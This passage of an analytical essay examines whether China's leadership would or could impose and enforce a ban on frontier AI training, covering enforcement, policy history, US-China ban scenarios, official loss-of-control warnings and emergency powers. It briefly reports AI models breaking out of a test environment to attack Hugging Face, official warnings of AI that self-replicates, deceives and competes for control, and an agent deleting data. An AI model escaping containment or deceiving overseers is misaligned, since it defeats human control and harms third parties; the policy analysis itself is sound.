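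Inspectors could also ask employees to report violations. Residents sent the environmental inspectors more than 135,000 complaints, but Karplus and Wu found that these did not generally identify the dirtiest plants. AI engineers would know much more about their employer's training runs than residents know about a power plant's emissions. But they would need to trust the state to protect them, and they would have few places outside the state to report violations. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, contrasts China with the United States, where courts, journalists and civil society groups influence AI policy.

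### The case for effective enforcement

A training ban would have a large advantage over pollution control because only fifteen or twenty Chinese developers seem able to train models near the frontier. Beijing could station its own inspectors at all of them and would need local officials mainly to search for hidden sites. The pollution studies also suggest that local officials protect companies less while Beijing is paying attention.

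The investigation of Shanghai party chief Chen Jining is a recent example of the effect central attention can have. Business Standard's *Xi probes Shanghai party chief, widening biggest shakeup in decades* (2026) notes that Chen ran the environment ministry from 2015 to 2017, when the central inspections began. On 24 November 2026 the Party announced that it was investigating him for unspecified violations of discipline and law. StepFun and the computing company Infinigence soon suspended their plans to list in Hong Kong, and the securities regulator began reviewing investments linked to Chen, according to The Standard's sources. Reuters has not established wrongdoing by either company.

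Beijing can evidently remove even a Politburo member who protects local companies, and the companies react within days. But there is no sign that Chen disobeyed an order about AI, so the case is only indirect evidence about a ban. His fall might make other city leaders more obedient, and it might also make them more careful about reporting bad news from companies they had supported.

Bartley sees a broader change, in which the Party treats AI as a matter of national security and controls it more directly. This challenges the older theory of fragmented authoritarianism, in which Chinese policy emerges from bargaining among ministries and local governments. Computing may also become more centralised. The NDRC is drafting a plan to spend 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on a national network of data centres, most run by state-owned companies such as China Mobile, according to The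 Decoder's *Beijing's $295 billion AI buildout would require 80 percent domestic chips*.

This would take many data centres out of local officials' control, but state-owned companies do not always follow the rules. When the environment minister made a surprise visit to Henan province in 2023, his team found several state-owned energy and steel companies breaking pollution rules (Air Quality Life Index, *China’s environment chief names and shames state-owned pollution cheats in snap inspection*, 2023). City officials would find it hard to inspect a data centre owned by China Mobile, so Beijing would have to do it.

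### What an order to companies would miss

Even if every developer obeyed the ban, people could keep using and modifying published models they had already downloaded. A secret project could start from one of these models and avoid much of the cost of training its own. It would still need large computing clusters to go far beyond the frontier and reach superintelligence.

A ban on publishing future models would stop this problem from growing. But Xi promoted sharing AI models at the 2026 World AI Conference, according to Business Standard, so officials might hesitate to propose such a ban.

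An order would also have less force over staff and subsidiaries abroad. Beijing could pressure founders and managers who were in China, as in the Manus case, but it would have less influence over an engineer who had settled abroad with a family and joined a foreign company.

Many Chinese technology companies have an offshore parent company, which could help them evade a ban by owning a new laboratory outside China. Beijing has tightened its limits on foreign listings by companies with this structure, and StepFun was dismantling its offshore structure before it suspended its plans to list in Hong Kong. The more companies bring their ownership back to China, the easier a ban would be to enforce.

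Military research is a more serious gap. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) notes that China's leaders want AI to strengthen the armed forces as well as the economy. Under the Legislation Law, the Central Military Commission makes the rules for the armed forces, so a State Council licence requirement would not automatically apply to military laboratories. Xi chairs the commission and could order it to impose the same requirement, but the CAC would probably lack the access to check whether the military obeyed.

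There is no public evidence that the Chinese military is training a frontier model, though a classified project would leave little of it. Such a project would need only a small share of the country's chips, but it would probably need engineers from the leading developers, and their disappearance from public work might reveal it.

The leadership might also openly exempt military research, perhaps because it feared that the United States was continuing its own. A developer that wanted to keep its engineers and chips together would then have a strong reason to offer them to the military.

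## Why the leadership wants AI development to continue

Since at least 2017, China's leaders have treated AI as a way to catch up with the United States. They have tightened and loosened their control over AI companies several times in that period, but they have never stopped promoting the technology. A training ban would mean giving up the attempt to catch up while China is still behind, which is the main reason to doubt that they would order one.

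### Promotion, control and easing since 2017

Singer and Sheehan divide this history into four phases. In their account, policy depends on how strong the leadership thinks the economy is and how far it thinks Chinese AI lags behind the United States. The leadership tightens control when it feels strong and loosens it to promote growth when it feels weak.

| Phase | Economy | Perceived position in AI | Policy |
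|---|---|---|---|
| "Go-Go Era", 2017 to early 2020 | Growth of about 6.5% a year | Behind, with a chance to catch up | Subsidies, state investment and few rules |
| "Crackdown Era", 2020 to late 2022 | Growth of 8.4% in 2021 | Level or ahead in fields such as face recognition | Fines, investigations, rules on algorithms and deepfakes |
| "Catch-Up Era", late 2022 to early 2025 | Growth of 3.1% in 2022; youth unemployment of 21.3% in June 2023 | Clearly behind after ChatGPT | Softer rules and more attention to growth |
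| "Crossroads Era", from early 2025 | Weak | Close to the frontier after DeepSeek-R1 | Rapid adoption, with some new controls |

The first phase began with the State Council's AI development plan, which aimed for China to lead the world in AI by 2030. China's share of global equity funding for AI start-ups rose from 11 per cent in 2016 to 48 per cent in 2017. Officials saw AI mainly as a set of separate tools, such as face and speech recognition. By 2020 many in the Party believed that China had caught up in these fields and stricter rules would therefore do little harm.

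The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 ended that confidence, a month after Washington restricted exports of advanced chips. In 2023 the CAC softened its draft rules on generative AI, which had required all training data and outputs to be true and accurate. Zhang Linghan, a leading Chinese scholar of AI, titled her analysis of the change "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security", echoing a common Party phrase. An official who believes this will see halting development as a danger in itself.

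After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Chinese AI looked strong while the economy remained weak. Venture investment in the country's AI start-ups fell by nearly half in the first quarter from a year earlier. Singer and Sheehan consider this the first time since 2017 that Chinese AI and the economy moved in opposite directions.

Their own figures don't fully fit that claim. From 2017 to 2019, the economy grew steadily, China was still behind in AI, and policy was permissive. Policy therefore matched the perceived distance from the United States in all three completed phases, but matched the state of the economy in only two. Three phases are too few to prove much, but if distance is the better guide, the widening gap in late 2026 should make the leadership less willing to restrain its developers.

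The government's controls on technology companies have also been much narrower than a training ban. In the crackdown, regulators fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices and wrote rules on recommendation algorithms, but they did not limit research on larger models. Some newer controls protect that research. Officials in Zhejiang reportedly screen DeepSeek's prospective investors and have told headhunters to stop recruiting its staff. The travel restrictions and draft export licences of 2026 have a similar purpose. The government presumably guards its developers this closely because it wants them to keep working.

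Regulation may still become stricter. Beijing confirmed in May 2026 that it was speeding up work on a national AI law, according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. It is unclear whether the law would restrict development as well as products.

### The AI+ plan and the 15th Five-Year Plan

The State Council's AI+ plan of August 2025 calls for adoption of new smart devices, AI agents and similar products to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. By 2035, China should have entered a new stage as an "intelligent economy" and "intelligent society". The plan covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. None of its numerical targets concerns the capability of the best Chinese models.

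The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, continues in this direction. In its October 2025 proposals for the plan, the Party's Central Committee called for the full implementation of AI+ and for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in key technologies, including chips and basic software. The final plan aims to "enhance the level of digital and intelligent development", as quoted by Hong Kong's Innovation, Technology and Industry Bureau (2026).

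The Standing Committee could still order a ban, because it could change the targets in either plan whenever it wanted. But lower officials have already made promises based on those targets. Liaoning, a north-eastern province, responded to the AI+ initiative by promising an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan (about $14 billion) by 2027. If Beijing wanted Liaoning to enforce a ban, it would have to assure officials there that missing this target would not hurt their careers.

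*PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (Fu, 2025) describes a growing group of AI skeptics in China's media, universities and policy circles, who complain about poorly coordinated projects and think AI may bring less growth than others expect. Fear of unemployment has risen sharply over two years and seems to have reached senior officials, according to Sheehan's *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*. In *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire*, Singer thinks China might be the first country to deal with the effects of nationwide AI adoption on its labour market.

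These worries are mostly about the use of AI, so they are a better argument for slowing AI+ than for banning frontier training. Training a larger model does not put anyone out of work until companies start using it. If unemployment alone drove policy, Beijing might restrict AI services in some occupations and let laboratories keep training frontier models.

### Self-reliance and American chip controls

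The Party uses "self-reliance" to mean that China can make its key technologies at home, so that no foreign government can cut them off. *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025) reports that Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 to build "autonomous and controllable" AI hardware and software. The aim is partly economic, but it also concerns security, because a country that runs its factories, hospitals and armed forces on foreign AI is vulnerable to whoever supplies the models and chips.

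This aim is older than the American chip controls. At a Politburo meeting in October 2018, Xi called AI a strategic means of winning the initiative in global technological competition. But the controls of October 2022 made the danger much more concrete. Singer and Sheehan write that the controls appeared to pose a major and perhaps existential risk to Chinese AI. Their effect was modest at first, because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips and Nvidia designed new ones that complied with the rules, but nobody in Beijing could have known that in 2022.

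Washington later relaxed some controls, but this did not restore trust. In 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, described chip exports as a way to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". The remark reminded many in China of the Opium Wars, according to openDemocracy. If leaders believed Lutnick, they had reason to refuse American chips even when they could buy them, and officials did steer companies away from Nvidia's H20 that summer.

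A training ban would do limited harm to China's self-reliance in chips, at least in the first year. Chinese developers use domestic chips mostly to run models, which they could keep doing. But a ban would end large training runs on domestic chips, like Meituan's, from which Chinese chipmakers learn where their hardware and software fail under the heaviest loads.

Beijing's desire for self-reliance makes an agreement with the United States harder for it to accept. It is already reluctant to depend on American companies for chips. It is unlikely to be comfortable with a joint ban, because China's security would then depend on American laboratories stopping their work, which Beijing could not ensure by itself.

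### General intelligence or wide use

How much the leadership would lose from a training ban depends on what it wants from AI. It may be seeking artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, or it may mainly want ordinary companies and public services to use AI. Thompson (2026) recalls in *How China Thinks About AI* that several experts long insisted China was not "AGI-pilled", meaning that its government and laboratories were not focused on AGI.

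Johnson makes the fullest case that the Chinese government seeks AGI. The 2017 plan already included research on theories of general AI. In 2020 the city of Beijing, with support from two national ministries, founded the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence to build agents with the core mental abilities of humans. City measures in 2023 referred to "exploring new paths toward AGI", and Shanghai began its own AGI programme in April 2025. That month Xi urged the Politburo to seize the advantage in AI. Johnson also quotes Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, who called AGI a certainty and artificial superintelligence the ultimate goal.

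The institute is probably the best evidence in this list, because it has an explicit research mission and years of state support. Some of the other evidence is weaker. The Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean general-purpose AI, which fits any large language model. Johnson mentions a 2023 national competition on it in Wuhu with more than 300 project teams, but the competition's title referred to applications, and few of those teams can have been trying to match the human mind. He also concedes that Xi did not use the term in 2018. Johnson calls the agents and devices in the AI+ plan "applied AGI", which goes well beyond what the targets require.

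A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi's April 2025 speech argues that China believes it can win the competition through adoption rather than by reaching AGI first. Since 2020, Xi has called for science to serve economic needs, among other goals. After ChatGPT appeared, the government worked on market reforms and nationwide access to computing and data. These priorities suggest that it was not rushing to build a single dominant model.

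Chinese executives describe the policy in similar terms. Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy* covers a panel that included Moonshot's president, a senior Tencent executive and Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy. They broadly agreed that China treats AI as a productivity upgrade for the whole economy rather than a race to AGI. But they had good reason to reassure their international business audience, and Moonshot trains some of China's most capable models.

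Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, offers a way to reconcile this evidence. Chinese companies are working on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, but they have less computing power than American companies and think rapid takeoff is far away. Policymakers seem to agree, so they focus on adoption and reliable supply chains. On this view, Beijing has not rejected AGI but sees little reason to plan around it yet.

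Judging by the targets and most official behaviour, the state's main aim is wide use of AI, though it also funds research towards AGI. As Johnson stresses, the two aims support each other, because better models are useful to more companies, whose payments help fund further research. But much of the money for frontier training comes from private companies, and Xi does not necessarily share Wu's ambitions for Alibaba. If AGI matters more to the companies than to the state, the leadership would lose less by stopping AGI research.

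A ban limited to frontier training would therefore do relatively little harm at first to a strategy of wide use. Doctors could keep using DeepSeek to help plan treatment, and hotels could keep using it for customer service. Developers could also improve smaller models for particular industries, as long as they stayed below the limit. China could still meet its 2027 adoption target, whereas a ban on public AI services would make that almost impossible.

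A ban would hurt China more the longer it lasted. If American models kept improving, foreign customers would have less reason to choose Chinese ones, and Chinese companies would compete with rivals that had better AI. A leadership that was relying on AGI for national power would feel the loss immediately, but even one that cared only about adoption would probably want newer models after several years.

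### Competition under three kinds of ban

Thompson often hears Americans argue that the United States must slow down, that it cannot do so unless China does, and that China will not. Chinese officials can make the same argument with the countries reversed. China is behind, though, so it would gain and lose different things by stopping.

A simple formula shows the effect on China's lag. Let *g* be the lag when the ban begins and *d* the number of months in which American developers continue while Chinese ones stand still. When China resumes training, the lag is roughly

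lag = g + d

Both sides of the formula are measured in months of American progress, assuming a constant speed. The formula leaves out any illegal training during the ban and faster catch-up afterward, when Chinese developers could learn from newer American models. The table compares China's average lag of about seven months with a hypothetical lag of two months.

| Situation | *d* | Lag after starting 7 months behind | Lag after starting 2 months behind |
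|---|---|---|---|
| China bans alone for 12 months | 12 | 19 months | 14 months |
| The United States matches the ban for 12 months | 0 | 7 months | 2 months |
| The United States pretends to match it; China finds out after 6 months and resumes | 6 | 13 months | 8 months |

If China banned advanced AI development alone, it would remove the risk of one of its own laboratories losing control of a dangerous model. It would also save money and could keep using its existing models. But a superintelligence built in the United States would endanger China too, so Beijing would give up influence over the outcome and still face the worst of the danger. Chinese networks would also be exposed to American models that were getting better at finding software flaws. A three-month pause would increase China's lag behind the United States only from seven months to ten, so the leadership might tolerate a short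 ban as a warning to developers or an opening offer in negotiations.

After a Chinese ban, Americans could also no longer argue against slowing down on the grounds that China will not. This might persuade Washington to follow, but people Qian met there told her that the United States needed a larger lead before it could feel comfortable slowing down, and nobody could tell her how large. If no lead is ever enough, Washington might see a Chinese ban as a good time to extend its own. President Trump has compared giving up AI development to killing the goose that lays the golden eggs, according to NBC News.

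**If the United States matched the ban**, the effect on China would depend on where the two countries had to stop. If every laboratory stopped at its current level, China would stay seven months behind for as long as the ban lasted. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told the Guardian that Beijing sees American calls for a slowdown as attempts to lock in the American lead.

A common ceiling would be much better for China. A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would let Chinese developers use much more computing than they do now, while any American developer that had already reached the limit would have to stop. China could close most of the gap without breaking the agreement. Washington would probably object for this reason. Even Amodei, who wants a slowdown, wants to keep the democracies' lead over autocracies "as large as possible".

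Either version would give China time, which it currently lacks. Its chipmakers could improve their products while the most demanding use of American chips was on hold. Competition would also shift towards adoption and manufacturing, where China is stronger. Amodei expects export controls and measures against distillation to widen the American lead significantly over three to five years, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国回应AI"放缓论"倡多边主义 学者指中美AI合作需剥离战略竞争*. If he is right, China's bargaining position will worsen, and a matched ban would benefit it more now than later.

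If the United States appeared to match the ban but did not, China would fall behind just as it would if it banned development alone, but it would believe that it was safe. It might learn the truth only when an American company released a new model or the US government used one. A secret three-month training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need only 30,000 H100s, perhaps 0.15 per cent of the world's leading AI chips.

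The United States would have some trouble keeping AI development secret, because employees talk to journalists and companies have to answer to courts and Congress. A classified government project would be harder to discover. Beijing also has little means of checking what American companies do now. It has only Altman's and Amodei's word that their companies slowed internal development in recent months, which Altman said hurt his company's ability to compete.

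A narrower gap would make a freeze at current levels easier for China to accept, because it would leave China only two months behind instead of seven. It would also make continuing more tempting, because a few months of good progress could put China ahead. Cheating would matter more too, since six months of secret work by the leading country would turn a two-month lag into eight months. Near the threshold of superintelligence, those six months could determine which country reached it first. The two countries might therefore trust each other least when they were nearly equal, even though a ban would seem fairest to them then.

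If China is far behind, it has less chance of winning and so gives up less by stopping. If the lag really is growing towards nine months, a matched ban should become more attractive to Beijing, provided its leaders believe the estimates. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a Global Times article, quotes Chinese experts who attribute the American debate to anxiety about China closing the gap. Leaders who believed the gap was closing would have more reason to continue AI development.

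The leadership's view of a ban also depends on how soon it expects superintelligence. If it expected superintelligence within two years, it would see a ban that the United States matched as a way to prevent both an American victory and a possible catastrophe. If it shares the view Chan describes, a ban would mean accepting losses now to prevent something distant. Believing that AI will be decisive would give the leadership more reason to want a matched ban and also more reason to fear stopping alone.

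### Official and expert refusals to slow down

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published his essay proposing to pace frontier AI. Asked about it two days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that spreading "threat narratives" about AI was in nobody's interest, Xinhua reported. Global Times called the essay a "Cold War script". On 15 September the ministry added that a few countries or companies could hardly find a workable solution alone, and called for a global framework with broad support. In another response, reported by NBC News, the ministry described AI development as a general trend that nobody can stop and urged countries to cooperate on the risks instead of holding the technology back.

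Most of this criticism was about China's place in the plan. Amodei had combined a slowdown with tighter export controls and called the Chinese Communist Party the chief authoritarian competitor, so Beijing would almost certainly have attacked the essay whatever it thought of slowing down. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Zhuang and Sheehan, 2026) finds that the official reaction dealt only lightly with pacing itself, and that the wider Chinese technology and policy community was more sceptical than opposed. Many people doubted Amodei's motives, and others doubted that the plan could work. Some influential policy specialists told Zhuang and Sheehan privately that they were increasingly worried about frontier risks and were interested in pacing as one response.

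Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told Lianhe Zaobao that export controls and similar measures can have legitimate security reasons. But he argued that they become competition policy if they are judged by whether they delay Chinese AI. In his view, China and the United States agree that safety matters but disagree about how it relates to development and who should write the rules. Premier Li Qiang also warned in June of "losing control" of technology, according to The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'*. The two governments had agreed in May to start talks on AI, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

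Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, gave the bluntest refusal to slow AI research. "Development is paramount," he told a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, arguing that regulators should not hold AI back over one worry or another. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) cites his remarks from the South China Morning Post, which published them the next day. Gong Ke agreed that evidence and market forces should set the pace, rather than powerful people with vested interests. He compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules exist alongside innovation, and called for a legal requirement that companies report incidents.

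Gao advises the government but does not decide its policy. *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理* (谢, 2026), an official news report on the forum, mentions neither him nor the dispute over slowing down. This is a small sign that Beijing was not using him to announce a position, although a short report leaves out most of what people say at a conference.

Gao would, however, restrict systems that could go beyond their original design or rewrite their own goals, according to Free Press Journal. Many people who fear superintelligence have such a system in mind, so a narrow training ban could be compatible with his view. But it would be hard to know which training runs to stop. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated the session, warned that developers may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they have set for it.

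## What could lead the leadership to order a ban

A training ban would become more likely if China's leaders came to see advanced AI as an urgent danger, if a serious incident frightened them, or if the United States agreed to stop at the same time. There are early signs of all three. Official texts now warn that AI could escape human control, the government has added AI to its emergency planning, and Xi and Trump discussed AI at three meetings in 2026.

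### Official warnings about loss of control

At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi called on China to "establish systems for technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response". *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) lists this among several official calls to prepare for AI emergencies. In a white paper on national security, the State Council then promised "tiered management" and a rapid response to risks from new technologies such as AI. But at the same session Xi urged the Politburo to seize the advantage in AI, so he was asking officials to manage the risks of fast development rather than slow it down.

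The AI Safety Governance Framework describes the danger in more detail. Two bodies under the CAC, the standards committee TC260 and the national computer emergency response centre, published it in September 2024 and have updated it every September since. Version 2.0, from 2025, warns that AI might suddenly become far more intelligent, acquire resources by itself, copy itself and become self-aware. It could then end up "competing with humanity for control", in the translation quoted by Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026). Version 3.0, published on 14 September 2026, describes AI as increasingly able to act on people's behalf, operate in the physical world and deceive.

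*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the countermeasures in version 2.0. Under these, humans should keep the final decision at critical stages, and developers should consider "circuit breakers and one-click control" to stop a running model in extreme situations. Another countermeasure asks developers to exclude sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and on missiles from training. This would restrict what a model learns but not how large or capable it becomes.

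The framework is not binding. Its acknowledgements list leading laboratories, universities, Alibaba and Huawei, so it is better evidence of what Chinese specialists think than of what the Standing Committee thinks. Sheehan and Singer conclude that it is written mainly for a Chinese audience, partly because the first version led to domestic technical standards within months. The warnings are therefore less likely to be only diplomacy. But loss of control is one of nearly thirty risks in the document, and the binding rules still deal mostly with political content.

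On 16 November 2026, an article in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The phrase usually refers to very rapid progress once AI systems can improve their own successors. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative an outlet. The post also notes that the article does not call for slowing down, and that some Chinese readers understand "intelligence explosion" as a looser "intelligence burst".

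| Text | Source | Standing | Danger or response it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remarks of April 2025 | Xi, to the Politburo | Sets the direction for the whole party-state | Need for monitoring, warning and emergency response |
| National security white paper, 2025 | State Council | Statement of policy, no new legal duties | Need to manage risks from new technologies by level |
| Framework 2.0, September 2025 | Two bodies under the CAC | Technical guidance | AI that copies itself and competes with humanity for control |
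| Framework 3.0, September 2026 | The same bodies | Technical guidance | AI that acts for people and deceives |
| Article of September 2026 | Chen Yixin, minister of state security | A minister's signed article | Threats to China's political system from hostile users of AI |
| *Qiushi* article, November 2026 | The Party's theory journal | Authoritative, but not an order | A threat to human survival |

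The most authoritative texts are also the vaguest. The framework describes AI taking power from humans, but Xi has not done so publicly. In July 2026 he told a conference in Shanghai that AI must always remain under human control, which is consistent with either a ban on superintelligence or a rule that factory robots must have an off switch.

Party publications also disagree with one another. In June 2026 the periodical *Red Flag Manuscript* published Yang Jianlei's *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么*, which describes AI as a tool of production without consciousness or moral responsibility. Yang lists panic about machines replacing humans among the misunderstandings that could lead to strategic misjudgement. But in January the *People's Daily* had published a dialogue on superintelligence with Zeng Yi, an AI researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. China Daily ran excerpts in English as *Superintelligence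 development* (2026), subtitled "Better slow than sorry", and noted that the views were not necessarily its own. The Party evidently tolerates both opinions in its press, so a single alarming article is weak evidence that the leadership has made a decision.

Ambiguous terms make these texts harder to interpret. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of AI "loss of control" in Chinese literature. In ordinary Chinese, the term can mean either that a machine breaks its rules or that people can no longer manage it, so an official who warns of it may be thinking of a faulty program that deletes files. "Controllable" is also ambiguous. In the phrase "autonomous and controllable", it means that foreigners cannot cut off the supply.

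### Danger to the Party and danger to humanity

Chen Yixin's article appeared on 13 September 2026 in *China Cyberspace*, a magazine the CAC manages. NDTV Profit's *China Spy Chief Warns Of AI Risks As Anthropic CEO Urges Brakes* calls it one of the clearest accounts so far of how China assesses the dangers of AI. Chen wrote that adversaries' abuse of AI could threaten China's "political security, institutional security and ideological security". He was most concerned about hostile forces using deepfakes and automated accounts to spread political rumours and divide society. He also warned of foreign spies collecting data with AI and of AI systems finding and exploiting software flaws.

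These dangers give the Party reasons to censor chatbots and protect networks, but little reason to stop its own laboratories. They may even lead it to speed up, because a state that expects attacks by foreign AI will want capable AI for its defence. CSET's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session* (2025) concludes from Xi's remarks to the Politburo in November 2025 that he seems to see AI as more helpful than harmful to the Party's control of the internet. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, considers the AI race in China inseparable from the need to preserve Party control.

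A superintelligence that nobody could control would end the Party's rule, whatever else it did. Sheehan and Singer write of the fear that AI could escape "human—and therefore the party's—control". The leadership could act on this fear without adopting Western ideas about existential risk. It has spent years preventing any company or billionaire from becoming an independent centre of power, and it could apply the same reasoning to AI. This may be the easiest way for the Party to get from its existing beliefs to a training ban.

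The leadership would also have to believe that a Chinese laboratory could cause the disaster. So far, official writers have mostly described the danger as coming from abroad. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Zhong Yan wrote in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website, that more and more people see loss of control as a real risk, but blamed America's market-led approach and its limited attention to safety. Zhong argued that China should speed up governance while developing AI, and should never refuse to develop it.

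The people who build Chinese models seem to worry less than the framework does. Some engineers told Mint that an existential threat looked distant because their models were still months or more behind American ones. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now take artificial general intelligence seriously but not superintelligence. The companies' view matters because the leadership depends on them for much of its technical knowledge. But that view could change quickly. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and an engineer who saw that succeed would have better evidence of danger than any article in *Qiushi* could provide.

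For now, most outside observers see no change of policy. In Mint's reading, Beijing recognises the threat but wants to catch up first, and jacquesthibs notes that some may take the *Qiushi* article as the journal's own view. Cowhig (2026), a translator's blog post, dismisses American doomsday talk as a distraction and describes Chinese leaders as more interested in how AI could serve Xi's political programme. These readings fit the evidence, because none of the official warnings changed an adoption target or limited a training run. A Central Committee document on the limits of AI development would be a much stronger sign of a policy change, as would a smaller technical step, such as adding a computing threshold to the list of projects that need expert ethics review.

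### What the emergency system could shut down

China's Emergency Response Law already provides a framework for acting quickly in a disaster. It divides the response into four phases, which governments have used for earthquakes, industrial accidents and epidemics. Zhang and colleagues describe how the phases could apply to frontier AI. The last column of the table lists their proposals, which are not powers that officials have today.

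| Phase | Aim | Proposed measures for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Reduce the risk and plan the response | Safeguards tied to levels of dangerous capability; a direct line between developers and the government |
| Monitoring and early warning | Notice an emergency as early as possible | Regular tests for dangerous capabilities; checks on suspicious requests; a watch for AI copying itself between computers |
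| Response and rescue | Contain the emergency and limit harm | Suspension of public and internal access to the most dangerous models; reports to regulators |
| Recovery and reconstruction | Learn from what happened | Investigations that avoid blame; updated safeguards; regular exercises |

The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 listed "artificial intelligence security" with earthquakes and infectious diseases among the fields that need "mass monitoring and prevention". Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering AI catastrophes. The list directs officials to watch for AI incidents, but it does not give them power over laboratories. The listed fields also get very different amounts of attention.

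TC260 published a more specific guide for generative AI services in September 2025, after a draft in December 2024. It sorts security incidents into ten categories and four severity levels, and it covers AI-generated cyberattacks, tampering with models and hidden backdoors. It recommends that providers monitor requests and answers automatically, respond quickly to incidents and review their response afterwards. The guide is a technical recommendation and does not authorise anyone to close a company.

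The guide also deals with services, whereas the Hugging Face attack began in a test that included an unreleased model. If a similar attack began in a test at a laboratory in Hangzhou, the guide would be of limited use until the attack reached somebody else's network.

The Emergency Response Law itself gives governments much stronger powers. After a major accident, they can close sites, restrict the use of equipment and suspend business activities that could make the harm worse. After an incident that threatens public security, they can also control the supply of electricity to an affected area. The Cybersecurity Law lets the State Council approve temporary limits on network communications in a particular region. Together, these powers would probably be enough to take a chatbot offline and switch off the data centre that runs it on the first day of an emergency, but they would do little to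 stop people from using model weights that had already been published.

The emergency law's powers are less suitable for a lasting ban, because they cover sudden events that cause or may cause serious harm, and governments have to end the measures once the danger is under control. An unusually capable model that had harmed nobody would be hard to describe as a sudden event, although a frightened leadership could probably stretch the definition. The law could give officials time to prepare a more lasting order, such as a State Council licence requirement.

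### Acting before an incident

Zhang and colleagues want the state to act earlier. They propose that regulators require developers to test for catastrophic risks and to maintain *frontier safety policies*. Under such a policy, a developer commits in advance to specific measures if a model reaches a certain level of dangerous capability. For example, if tests showed that a model could give real help to someone making a biological weapon, the developer might have to protect the weights more strictly or delay release. The rule does not depend on agreement about when such a model will appear.

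In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, published a voluntary framework with "yellow lines" and "red lines" for AI models. A model that approaches a yellow line needs more protection and oversight, and crossing a red line can lead to limits on the model's release or further development. The framework covers cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. It also recommends predicting a model's capabilities before development starts, which a training ban would also require.

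Weng Chunlu, a doctoral student at the Central Party School, uses the image of an AI "Chernobyl accident" in *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (2025) to argue for safety thresholds, worst-case planning and backup systems. The paper is not a statement by the school, but many of China's future officials will study there.

Chinese AI companies have done less on safety than they promised. Seventeen of them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance, signed safety commitments in December 2024 that include testing models before release. Concordia AI later found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations. MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI also signed the international commitments made in Seoul in May 2024, which required signatories to publish a safety framework, and none of the three has done so. Five of the seventeen other Seoul signatories also failed to publish one, so the problem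 is not limited to Chinese companies. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its own commitment to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Zhang and colleagues see this as a reason to make such commitments binding.

Capability thresholds would catch a dangerous model that needed little computing power to train, which computing thresholds would miss. But a developer can't test a model's capabilities until the model is at least partly trained. Tests on checkpoints during training would give some warning, and predictions from smaller models might give a little more. The developer would produce both, and could avoid finding a dangerous capability by not looking very hard. The proposal would therefore work best together with limits on computing power.

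### What kind of incident would be enough

China has already had a minor AI scare. In early 2026 an open-source agent called OpenClaw spread quickly through technology companies and local governments. The national emergency response centre warned that the agent could misunderstand instructions and delete emails or important production data. Central regulators soon restricted its use at state-owned companies and government agencies. A state-backed industry alliance told organisations to monitor their agents in real time and shut down any risks they found. The authorities did not stop companies from developing more capable agents.

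The response to OpenClaw was reasonable, since the harm came from careless use and officials could reduce it without restricting research. It also suggests how the government would handle a somewhat larger incident. If a Chinese agent damaged a bank's systems, regulators would probably suspend that product, investigate the company and inspect its competitors. They treated Didi in roughly this way. After a harmful leak or a wave of political deepfakes, they would tighten the rules on services.

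An incident would be more likely to lead to a training ban if several things were true. The model would probably have to be Chinese, because Beijing could blame an incident with an American model on American regulation. The cause would have to be the model's own goals or capabilities rather than a careless user. Other laboratories would have to be close to building something similar, because otherwise closing one company would seem sufficient. The harm would probably also have to be severe. Zhang and colleagues define an AI catastrophe as one that causes at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage, a threshold they compare with the top tier of China's disaster relief plan.

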